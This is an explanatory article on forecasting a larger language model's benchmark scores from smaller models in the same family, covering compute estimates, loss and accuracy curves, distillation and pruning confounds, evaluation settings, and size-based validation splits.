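# Forecasting a larger model's benchmark scores from smaller models in the same family

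## What is being forecast, and from what

Developers often release a language model in several sizes, all trained in much the same way. Forecasting within such a family means using the smaller models' benchmark scores to estimate a larger model's score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. Suppose a developer has trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), has run all three on a mathematics benchmark, and is considering a model with 70 billion. If every model is trained on the same amount of text, the large one would take almost six times as much computation as the three small ones together, so the developer would like to know its score before paying to train it.

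Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, write a model's score as Yᵢⱼ(s, t), a number between 0 and 1, where i is the model family, j is the benchmark, s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads during training). In the example, the developer knows Yᵢⱼ at s = 1, 3 and 8 billion and wants to forecast it at s = 70 billion. Two training runs with the same s and t start from different random numbers, so they will not score exactly the same. The target of the forecast is therefore a typical value, μᵢⱼ(s, t), which may be the mean or the median. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, estimate that a different random start can change the loss by up to about 4%.

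Choshen and colleagues also define a family strictly, as models that share an architecture and a source of training data and differ only in parameter count and number of training tokens. Released families usually meet that definition only loosely, because developers often vary the training recipe a little from one size to the next. The recipe is everything besides size that shapes a model, from the data to the optimiser settings. Polo and colleagues treat base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the instruction-tuned versions made from them as separate families, because the extra training changes scores in ways that size does not explain.

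### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Parameters and tokens together determine training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that go into training. The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × s × t.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive the factor of six by counting operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which processes the token, uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, for two operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much computation, adding four more. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. It applies to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

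The formula matches a worked example in the European Commission's guidelines on AI models, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs. If the developer in the opening example trains every model on 2 trillion tokens, the 8-billion model takes 9.6 × 10²² FLOPs and the 70-billion model 8.4 × 10²³. The extrapolation ratio, which is the size or compute of the forecast model divided by that of the largest model in the fit, is then 8.75 on either measure. If the large model gets 10 trillion tokens instead, the ratio is still 8.75 in size but almost 44 in compute, so a forecast "nine times beyond the data" can mean quite different things depending on which measure the forecaster used.

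A large model trained briefly and a small model trained for a long time can use the same compute, C, but their scores may differ. Polo and colleagues object to earlier benchmark forecasts partly for this reason.

### Loss and benchmark accuracy

Much of the research on forecasting concerns loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave each a probability of one twentieth would have a loss of 3.0.

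Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in parameters, in tokens and in compute, provided that a shortage of one of the others does not hold the model back. In their experiments, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. If that rate held from 8 to 70 billion parameters, a little over three doublings, the loss would fall by about 15%. It cannot fall all the way to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and later formulas therefore add a constant:

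L = E + a × C⁻ᵇ.

Here E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are positive numbers that the forecaster estimates from the smaller models. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above E by the same factor, so on logarithmic axes this part forms a straight line that is easy to extend.

Loss often behaves like this, but the reason is less settled. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics research, describes one explanation that starts from the data. A few patterns in text account for much of its variation, many others account for little, and their importance declines as a power law. More parameters and more data let a model capture more of the less important patterns, and the remaining error also follows a power law. The argument comes from a simplified mathematical model of learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power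 law as an empirical description of a limited range, since different ranges can have different slopes.

Benchmark accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, needs another kind of curve because it has limits at both ends. If accuracy rose 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, a model that now scores 50% would score an impossible 110% after six more increases. The floor is the score of a very weak model, which is 25% for guessing among four options and close to zero when the model must write out a numerical answer. The ceiling may be below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. Between the two, accuracy usually climbs slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. This shape would result if each question became answerable at some scale, with most questions bunched around a middle value and a few much easier or harder.

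The Delphi models, which the open-development project Marin trained at increasing compute budgets, show the lower half of such a curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested them on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. Every model below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%, which gave little sign that the model at 10²³ FLOPs would score 25.9%.

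The S-shape is a convention with good reasons behind it, but it is not a law, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that no single family of formulas seems to describe how all benchmarks scale. Multiple-choice accuracy is harder to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, a problem that *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* traces across five model families and twelve benchmarks. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.3. It gets the question wrong if the strongest wrong option has 0.4, but right if the wrong options have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well, and a good forecast of loss does not supply them.

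### Extrapolation and held-back models

Estimating the score of a 5-billion-parameter model from models with 3 and 8 billion parameters is interpolation, because the target lies inside the range of the data. Extending the forecast to a 70-billion-parameter model in the same family is extrapolation, which depends far more on whether the chosen formula still holds outside that range. Several curves may fit three points equally well and then diverge widely beyond them.

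The Delphi runs allow a direct comparison of interpolation and extrapolation, though for loss and not benchmark scores. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 of these runs, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, to predict the final loss on Paloma, a collection of test texts. When the researchers left out one compute budget at a time and predicted it from the others, which is mostly interpolation, the average error was 0.0044. On seven larger runs held out of the fit, the average error was 0.0093. The largest of these used 333 times the compute of the biggest run in the fit, and its error was 0.032, which is still small for a loss but about seven times the 0.0044 average.

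Forecasters test whether a method works by holding some models back. They fit the curve to the smaller models, called the training models in the statistical sense (every model in the family has been trained). They use somewhat larger models, the validation models, to choose between methods, such as two shapes of curve. The largest are the test models, whose scores they compare with the forecast once, at the end. Without the test models, a forecaster could keep trying formulas until one happened to give the right answer.

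### Three problems that are easily confused

The developer in the opening example has to forecast the scores of a model that does not exist yet. The best preparation is a model ladder, a set of models of increasing size trained on the same recipe for the purpose of forecasting. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early case, in which OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code from smaller models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results from it.

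OpenAI also registered predictions for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate in each group, using models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were close, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. This was a narrower achievement than forecasting GPT-4's overall HumanEval score of 67%. The logarithm of a pass rate keeps changing at levels where accuracy looks flat, and the method needed problems that every small model could solve at least occasionally.

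More recently, Marin registered a forecast for the largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the model card of a smaller Delphi model, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. Marin forecast benchmark scores in two steps, first from compute to a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, and then from that measure to accuracy.

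An outside researcher usually has no ladder, but can run a backtest on a released family by forecasting the largest model's score from the smaller models and comparing the forecast with the known score. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) did this for the 12-billion-parameter model in Pythia, an open family. The forecasts were useful as long as the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, and became unreliable when only smaller ones were available. The quantity forecast was again a logarithm of the pass rate, not accuracy.

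A backtest takes few resources and has a known answer, but it only partly reproduces the developer's problem. The researcher cannot add another small model where the curve is uncertain, and has to accept any changes the developer made to the recipe between sizes. Van Adrichem and colleagues name the scarcity of open ladders as the main limitation of their forecasting study. Only Delphi, of the five families they used, was a ladder trained on one data recipe. They could not tell how much of their error came from the method and how much from the families.

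Predicting a trained model's missing scores from its other scores is a different problem, although papers on it use much of the same vocabulary. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with fewer than a quarter of the cells filled. They found that two underlying numbers per model account for most of the variation, and their method recovered hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. Such a method can save a lot of evaluation work, but it cannot help a developer whose 70-billion-parameter model has no scores. Polo and colleagues make the same distinction between their own work and the "observational scaling laws" of Ruan and colleagues (2024), whose experiments assumed that the large model had already been trained and tested on some benchmarks. The 4.6-point error in filling in a table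 is therefore weak evidence of the error to expect when extrapolating from small models to a large one.

### Who uses the forecasts

Developers use these forecasts to decide what to train. MIT News' *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* says that training a model can cost millions of dollars, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Conformalized Scaling Laws* describes loss forecasts that guide decisions costing hundreds of millions. A developer can train small models on two mixtures of data, extrapolate the results for each to the larger size, and spend the large budget on the mixture with the better forecast. These forecasts can be wrong about the scores and still be useful if they rank the two mixtures correctly. Deciding whether a 70-billion-parameter model will be good enough to sell is harder, because the predicted score itself has to be accurate.

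*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates what score models can reach with a given amount of compute, using thousands of models from many developers. Its curve follows the best results at each level of compute, so a developer can use it as a standard to compare a family's forecast with, but it does not predict how a particular family will do.

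Safety teams want to know at what scale a dangerous capability may appear, so they can prepare tests and safeguards before the model exists. OpenAI gave this as a reason for its predictions in 2023. Under the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers who sign estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties (*Safety & Security Chapter*, Future of Life Institute online edition). The Code does not prescribe a method. A developer could use a scaling curve to estimate the size or compute at which a score would cross some threshold, but would still have to add a date from its own training plans and show that the benchmark measures the danger.

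The smooth behaviour of loss is also least helpful for this use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that total loss is predictable before training, while individual capabilities can appear in sudden transitions that break the extrapolation. The review describes how Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on the task in question so that the capability showed up earlier. They could then predict whether a capability would emerge in models with up to four times more compute, far less than the factor of 300 in Marin's forecast of loss.

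## Checking that the models in a family are comparable

A curve fitted to the small models of a family can forecast the large one's scores only if size is the main difference between them. Models that share a name may not meet this condition, because developers often train each size in whatever way makes it most useful. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google trained its 27-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens of text in the ordinary way. Google trained the 9-billion and 2-billion models on 8 trillion and 2 trillion tokens by distillation, which trains a model to match a larger model's predictions. A line through the three models' scores therefore combines the effects of size, amount of data and distillation.

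The table below compares four later series, using *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Meta's model card *Llama 3.2 1B*, and *Ministral 3* (2026), a paper from the French company Mistral. The token count for Llama 3.1 is the figure Mistral gives for Llama 3 in general. Pruning means cutting parts out of a trained model to make a smaller one. MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design explained later.

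| Series | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Training tokens (trillions) | Distillation or pruning in pre-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 2, 4, 12, 14 | Distillation at every size | One recipe, with a large teacher |
| Qwen3 | Dense: 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32; MoE: 30, 235 | 36 at every size | None reported | Full training for the 32 and 235 only; the rest imitate these two |
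| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 3.2: 1, 3; 3.1: 8, 70, 405 | 3.2: up to 9; 3.1: about 15 | 1 and 3: pruning, then distillation from the 8 and 70 | Similar recipe in both releases |
| Ministral 3 | 3, 8, 14 | 1 to 3 | Every size: pruning and distillation from a 24-billion parent | Extra teacher for the 3-billion reasoning model |

### Tokens and the choice of horizontal axis

Gemma 3's 27B model has 27 times as many parameters as the 1B model and was trained on seven times as many tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6 × s × t, where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens, its training took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs against 1.2 × 10²², a ratio of 189. Alibaba's Qwen team ran all four Gemma 3 base models through a single evaluation pipeline. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the 1B model scored 3.7% and the 27B model 51.8%, a gain of 34 points for each tenfold increase in parameters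 but 21 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The trend looks steeper when scores are plotted against parameters because the benefit of the extra training text is then counted as an effect of size.

The steeper slope holds for a larger model only if training tokens keep growing at the same rate, which they did not in Gemma 3. Google tripled the tokens between the 4B and 12B models but added only a sixth between the 12B and 27B. A straight line through the 4B and 12B scores on MATH, extended to 27B, gives 58.0% with parameters on the horizontal axis and 52.5% with compute, which is less than a percentage point from the actual score. When the calculation is repeated on all 15 benchmarks that *Qwen3 Technical Report* covers, compute gives the closer forecast on 14. However, two points are weak evidence for a line, and scores level off as they approach a ceiling, which favours whichever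 axis gives the lower forecast.

A forecast can use either parameters or training compute as its measure of scale. If every model in the family was trained on the same number of tokens, as in Qwen3, the two rise in proportion and the choice makes no difference. If token counts vary, compute is the better default, but some developers do not publish token counts, which leaves only parameters. Van Adrichem and colleagues used parameters for the released families they studied and compute, in FLOPs, for the Delphi ladder.

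Parameters also need to be counted the same way for every model. Embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, make up about 30% of the parameters in Gemma 3 1B, compared with 5% in the 27B model. Excluding them raises the size ratio between the two models from 27 to 37.

### Distillation and pruning

In ordinary pre-training a model learns only which token actually came next. In distillation it learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to many possible next tokens. The student adjusts its own probabilities P_S to make this quantity as small as possible, where P_T are the teacher's probabilities and the sum runs over possible tokens x:

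−Σ P_T(x) × log P_S(x).

Distillation uses the usual loss but replaces the single correct token with the teacher's probabilities for the next token, so each token of text provides more information. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens with and without distillation. Its average score over three benchmarks was 60.3 with ordinary training and 67.7 with distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher.

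If a developer distils only the small models, the forecast for the large one will be wrong, and whether it is too high or too low depends on how the benefit of distillation varies with size. Suppose a forecaster draws a line through models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and extends it to 9 billion. The steps are equal on a logarithmic axis, so the forecast is twice the middle model's score minus the smallest model's score. If distillation added 10 points to the smallest model and 3 to the middle one, the line is too flat and the forecast is 4 points too low. If it added 7 points to both, the slope is right but the whole line, including the forecast, is 7 points too high.

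Flattening is plausible when the larger students approach the teacher's size and have less to learn from it, but distillation does not necessarily cause it. Google also distilled models with 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters from the same 7-billion-parameter teacher. Distillation lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 2 at each size (from 23 to 21, from 19 to 17 and from 17 to 15), so the benefit did not shrink as the students grew. However, these results are for perplexity, not benchmark scores, and all three students were far smaller than the teacher.

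A forecast based on the Ministral 3 models would greatly overestimate the MATH score of the larger model they were pruned from. Mistral pruned its 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion parameters, trained the result with the original model as teacher, pruned it again to 8 billion, and repeated the process to reach 3 billion. On MATH, the 3B, 8B and 14B base models scored 60.1%, 62.6% and 67.6%. A line fitted to these scores against the logarithm of model size predicts about 69% for a 24-billion-parameter model, but the original model scored 55.8%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the same method predicts 79.9%, and the original model scored 79.3%.

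The difference between the two benchmarks fits another of Mistral's experiments, in which a post-trained teacher greatly improved a 3B student's mathematics and coding but hardly changed its factual knowledge. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) has a similar finding in its title. Distillation may not fully explain the MATH scores, since the smaller models also trained on additional data that the parent may not have seen.

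The effect of distillation varies with the teacher and the length of training, so a forecaster cannot subtract a standard allowance for it. Mistral got better pre-training results with the 24-billion-parameter parent as the teacher than with the stronger Mistral Medium 3. Google found that a small teacher was better for short training runs and a large one for long runs, as measured by perplexity. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that even a teacher weaker than the student can help.

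Pruned models are also hard to place on the compute axis, because they benefit from earlier training that their own token counts leave out. *Small LLMs* (2026) compared two 4-billion-parameter models, each trained on 30 billion tokens. The one that started from random weights averaged 55.5% on eight benchmarks, while the one pruned from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 68.6%. The formula gives both models 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, but if the 8B model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that training took a thousand times as much compute. Neither figure gives the pruned model a sensible position on the curve.

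### When the teacher is the model being forecast

Qwen's post-training is a more serious problem for some backtests, because Alibaba put only the 32B and 235B models through its full four-stage process. It trained the five smaller dense models and the 30B MoE model first on answers generated by teacher models. It then had them generate their own answers and trained them to bring their token probabilities closer to those of the 32B or the 235B.

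The effect on scores is large. Alibaba compared distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, starting both from the same partly trained version of the 8B model. That version scored 55.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6%, while distillation raised it to 74.4% with a tenth of the computing time. The final models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 73.8%, 76.0% and 79.3% on the same exam, close behind the 32B model at 81.4%.

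When a forecaster hides the 32B model's score and predicts it from the smaller models, the test may suffer from what statisticians call leakage, because the 32B's behaviour may have shaped the smaller models' training. The forecast also could not have been made before the teacher models were trained, because the small models did not yet exist in their final form. The backtest may still show that a curve describes the finished series well, but it is little help to a developer deciding whether to train the largest model.

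Van Adrichem and colleagues define a family as models "trained in the same way", yet one of their test families is the six post-trained dense Qwen3 models. Their Qwen3 result is therefore weaker evidence about forecasting in advance than their Delphi result.

The same objection applies to forecasting Llama 3.1 8B or 70B from the two Llama 3.2 models, and to forecasting Mistral's 24B parent from Ministral 3. Forecasting Llama 3.1 405B from the 1B and 3B models is less of a problem. Those two did not learn from the 405B during pre-training, so there is no direct leakage, but their recipe still differs from that of the larger models. Dropping them leaves only the 8B and 70B, too few to show whether the trend bends. The problem is easier to fix for Qwen3, because using the base models avoids the distilled post-training.

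Google distilled all four sizes of Gemma 3 in pre-training and does not name the teacher model. The shared method makes the sizes easier to compare with one another, but anyone forecasting the scores of a fifth, larger Gemma 3 would have to assume that Google had a suitable teacher for that model too.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Unlike a dense model, an MoE model divides part of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3's MoE models have 128 experts per layer and use 8 for each token. The smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token.

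Neither the MoE model's total parameter count (30 billion) nor its active count (3 billion) puts it on the same curve as the dense models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, its base version scored 61.5%, while the dense 32B model scored 65.5%, the 14B 61.0% and the 4B 50.6%. A curve fitted to the dense models would therefore overpredict the MoE model's score by about 4 points using total parameters and underpredict it by more than 10 using active parameters. Using training compute instead does not solve the problem, because compute depends mainly on active parameters.

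Models in the same family can differ in design and training data as well as size. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five models. The two smallest have 5 and 8 billion parameters, but Google counts only 2.3 and 4.5 billion as "effective" because the rest are extra embeddings. The 12B model takes in images and sound without the separate encoders that other sizes use. The 26B is an MoE model with 3.8 billion active parameters, and the 31B is dense. Only the three smallest models were trained on audio. A curve fitted to the scores of all five would mix the effects of these differences with the effect of size.

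### Scores taken under different conditions

Even when models are trained identically, their scores are comparable only if they were tested the same way. The number of worked examples in the prompt, called shots, can affect the score. Alibaba reported 54.1% on MATH for the Qwen3 4B base model with four shots. Mistral got 40.5% for the same model with two shots in its own pipeline, which may also differ from Alibaba's in other ways. Both companies got 62.0% for the 14B model. The rise from 4B to 14B is therefore about 8 points on Alibaba's figures and more than 21 on Mistral's, and a forecaster who mixed the two sources could get almost any slope in between.

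Small models can be more sensitive to prompt format and scoring method. Google scored its Gemma 2 models on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, under 12 combinations of the two. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.1 points for the 2B model and about 1 point for the 9B and 27B models. A badly chosen format can therefore change the scores at the lower end of a curve while barely affecting those at the upper end.

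Reasoning settings matter much more on hard problems. Qwen3 32B scored 81.4% on AIME 2024 when it could write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and 31.0% when it could not. If the small models are tested without this reasoning and the large model is tested with it, the forecast will be far too low for a reason unrelated to scale. Limits on answer length and the number of attempts should also match across models. For AIME, Alibaba allowed up to 38,912 tokens per answer and averaged the scores from 64 attempts at each question.

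Benchmarks that use tools add more settings. Alibaba Cloud's release notes for Qwen3.5 give two scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. The model scored 69.0% with one method of clearing old search results from its working text and 78.6% with another.

### Released series and purpose-built ladders

Of the series in the table, the six dense Qwen3 base models come closest to a ladder. Alibaba pre-trained them on the same number of tokens in the same three stages and tested them in one pipeline. The largest is more than 50 times the size of the smallest. But Alibaba did not build them for forecasting, and outsiders cannot check the data.

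Model families built for studying scale leave less doubt about whether their models are comparable. Pythia, released by the research group EleutherAI in 2023, has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every size was trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same text in the same order, so compute rises in proportion to parameters. DataDecide, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, deliberately varies the data across 25 recipes, each with 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and repeats runs from different random starts. Its models train on about 100 tokens per parameter, so a tenfold increase in size means a hundredfold increase in compute, but the schedule is known and the same for every recipe. Pythia is better for testing a forecast over a wide range of sizes, and DataDecide is better for testing whether researchers can use small models' results to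 choose the right data for a larger one.

The model families with the most controlled training are relatively small. Pythia's largest model took about 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs to train and DataDecide's largest about 6 × 10²⁰, while Gemma 3 27B took roughly 100 times as much as Pythia's largest. Every DataDecide model is well below the compute at which the Delphi models began to score above the floor on grade-school mathematics. These controlled families can show that a forecasting method works when the training recipe is fixed and the benchmarks are easy enough for small models. Only the released series reach the sizes and harder benchmarks that most users care about.

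### A checklist for admitting or dropping a model

The forecaster should apply these checks before looking at the test model's score, because after seeing it they could easily find a reason to drop an inconvenient data point.

- Find the parameter and token counts. If tokens per parameter vary, use compute as the horizontal axis. If the token count is unknown, use parameters and say that differences in data may have affected the slope.
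- Find out how each model began. Drop a pruned or distilled model if the test model had ordinary training.
- Identify the teacher or parent. Drop any model that learned from the test model, however well it fits the curve.
- Keep dense and MoE models apart, and look for other changes in architecture or training data at particular sizes.
- Use only base models or only post-trained ones. For post-trained models, check that every size went through the same stages.
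- Take all scores from one pipeline with the same prompt, shots, reasoning setting, length limit and number of attempts. If no such set exists, run the tests again.
- If a difference seems minor, or if dropping the model would leave only two points, make the forecast with and without it and report both.

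## Dividing the models by size into training, validation and test sets

A forecaster with a set of comparable models has to decide which to fit and which to hold back. Choosing the test models at random, as is common in machine learning, makes the test too easy, because most of them will lie between two fitted models in size.

The seven dense Qwen2.5 models have 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. If two are chosen at random as test models, there are 21 possible pairs. Fifteen of these leave the 72B model in the fit, so neither test model is larger than all the training models. Only one pair consists of the two largest models. A random split therefore typically tests interpolation, such as estimating the 7B score when the 3B and 14B scores are known. Success at this is weak evidence about a forecast for a model several times larger than any in the fit.

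### An early example from BIG-bench

BIG-bench is a large collection of tasks that researchers contributed for testing language models. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, gathered 56,143 BIG-bench results for 51 models from six families. Each record gave the model's family and size, the task, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the score. They trained several statistical methods to predict the score from the other entries, and measured success mainly with R²:

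R² = 1 − Σ(forecast − actual)² / Σ(average − actual)².

An R² of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, and an R² of 0 means they were no better than predicting the mean of the actual test scores for every record.

With a random split, the two best methods reached an R² of just over 0.95 and a root-mean-square error of 5 percentage points. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to predict the score of a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on elementary mathematics with one worked example in the prompt. After a random split, the training data will probably contain the same model's scores on the same task with no examples and with two, along with the scores of slightly smaller and larger GPT-3 models, so the method only has to interpolate between similar results.

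The table shows results for increasingly hard splits. The first four rows are averages over several splits for a small neural network, one of the two best methods. Each of the last two rows comes from holding back a single model.

| Held-back results | R² | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| All of a model's results on a task | 0.93 | 6.2 |
| All of a family's results on a task | 0.89 | 7.4 |
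| Several families' results on a block of tasks | 0.86 | 8.4 |
| The largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 13.1 |
| The largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 27.1 |

Even the fourth row does not test extrapolation to larger models, because the training data still include the held-back models' scores on other tasks. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments are interpolation. Only the last two rows resemble forecasting a larger model, and their errors were roughly three to five times as large as the error with random records. Google's PaLM family was especially hard to predict. Its largest model has 540 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as the next largest, and no other family in the data reached that size.

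A random split can also hide differences between methods. Gradient-boosted trees, the other leading method, tied with the neural network on a random split of records, but on the fourth split their R² fell to 0.77, while the network's fell only to 0.86.

Forecasts of loss show the same pattern. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to a grid of their own training runs, which varied in both parameters and tokens. One was the Chinchilla law, a widely used formula that adds a term for parameters to a term for tokens. Its average error was 0.81% on randomly chosen runs inside the fitted range (R² = 0.992), but 5.17% on three runs beyond that range in both parameters and tokens.

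Their random test also favoured the formula that did worse outside the range. A more complicated law with nine fitted parameters had twice the Chinchilla law's error inside the range (1.66%) but a smaller error outside it (3.98%). Anyone who used only the random test would have confidently rejected the more complicated law. Its advantage outside the range is uncertain, though, because its error there varied considerably when the researchers repeated the fit on different samples of runs.

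### Splitting by size

A better test puts the models in order and holds back the top of the list.

1. Order the models by training compute, or by parameters if the token counts are missing.
2. Set the largest aside as test models, and do not look at their scores.
3. Fit each candidate method to the smallest models and forecast the scores of the middle ones, the validation models.
4. Choose the method with the best validation forecasts. This can settle the formula, the horizontal axis and the metric, such as whether to fit accuracy directly or to forecast the probability of the correct answer first.
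5. Refit the chosen method to the training and validation models together, changing nothing else.
6. Write down the forecast for the test models, then compare it with their scores once.

In step 4, the forecaster should compare all the methods by their error on the benchmark score. A method that forecasts probabilities may predict them with a tiny error and still forecast accuracy poorly.

The refit in step 5 matters because the validation models are the closest in size to the target. Leaving them out would waste the most useful data and lengthen the extrapolation. If the final forecast is poor, the forecaster can investigate why, but a method revised using the test scores needs new test models, usually from another family.

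A developer with a model ladder can follow the same steps, then refit the method to every model in the ladder, including the test models, to forecast a model that does not exist yet. The test error shows roughly how wrong that forecast might be, as long as the test forecast and the final forecast have similar extrapolation ratios.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used all three sets to forecast loss in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, validated them on models with 67 to 134 million, and tested them on models with 268 million. The validation models were about 2 to 4 times the size of the largest training model, and the test models were about 8 times its size.

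Choshen and colleagues, who also forecast loss, held back only the largest size in each family and fitted their formula to the rest, without a validation set. This is reasonable for comparing ways of collecting data for one fixed formula, but a forecaster who is also choosing the formula needs a validation set.

When runs differ in both parameters and tokens, the run that used the most compute may not be the largest model. Videau and colleagues therefore tried several ways of splitting a public collection of 404 runs. The Chinchilla law's error in forecasting loss was 0.77% when the held-back runs were chosen at random, 1.48% when they were larger models and 1.98% when they were trained for longer. In another test, they sorted the runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter and held back the eight runs in each group that used the most compute. The error was then 2.34%. A forecaster should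 hold back models that differ from the rest in the same way as the real target will, because doing well on a small model trained for longer does not show that a formula works for a larger model.

### Matching the validation ratio to the test ratio

A validation test is most useful when it is about as hard as the final forecast. The Qwen2.5 family can be split in several ways, some of which match the two difficulties better than others. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters, with the extrapolation ratio in size after each forecast.

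| Training models | Validation model | Ratio | Refit on models up to | Test model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 14 | 2.0 | 14 | 72 | 5.1 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 3 | 14 | 4.7 | 14 | 72 | 5.1 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 32 | 4.6 | 32 | 72 | 2.3 |

With the first split, researchers choose a method by how well it forecasts a model twice as large, then use it to forecast a model five times as large. Methods that agree closely at twice the size can differ at five times the size. Suppose the 7B model scores 70% on a benchmark and scores have been rising by 8 points with each doubling in size. A straight line and an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, with the same height and slope at that point, forecast 78.0% and 77.4% for a model twice as large, and 88.9% and 85.2% for one 5.1 times as large.

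A benchmark also has a limited number of questions, so the measured score is partly luck. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is about

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

With 500 questions and a score near 77%, the standard error is almost 2 points, three times the gap between the two forecasts for the model twice as large. Even if the S-shaped curve is exactly right, the measured score will land closer to the straight line about 43% of the time, and the forecaster will choose the wrong formula. At a size ratio of 5.1, the chance of this mistake falls to about 12%. This simplified calculation ignores errors in fitting the two curves, but it shows that testing on a model only twice as large does little to identify the better formula.

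The two ratios in the second split are nearly equal, at 4.7 and 5.1, but the first fit has only three models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can usually pass exactly through three points even if its shape is wrong, so a close fit is not evidence that the shape is right. The forecaster may have to compare only formulas with two adjustable numbers, or fix the floor and the ceiling in advance. Choshen and colleagues consider five models a safe number for forecasting loss, and the refit on models up to 14B uses that many. In the first two splits, the 32B model can serve as a second, nearer test model at a ratio of 2.3.

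The third split provides four models to fit and a validation forecast that is harder than the test forecast, but the forecaster uses the 32B model to choose the method. If the refit includes that model, the final forecast extends to a model only 2.3 times as large, so success would not show that the method works at a ratio of 5. Leaving the 32B model out of the refit would keep the test ratio at 5.1 but would ignore the most informative model.

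The split should depend on the real forecast. The developer in the opening example needs a forecast at a ratio of 8.75, but cannot test a similar ratio with only 1B, 3B and 8B models, because forecasting the 8B score at a ratio of 8 would leave only the 1B model to fit. Training a few much smaller models takes little compute and provides more models to fit, if their benchmark scores are above the floor. With 0.1B, 0.3B and 1B models to fit, the 8B model can serve as a validation model at a ratio of 8.

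### What one validation model can decide

Many families have too few models to use more than one for validation. One is enough to rule out a method whose forecast is far off, such as 90% when the model scores 60%. It is also enough for choosing between two methods when their forecasts differ by much more than the noise in the score.

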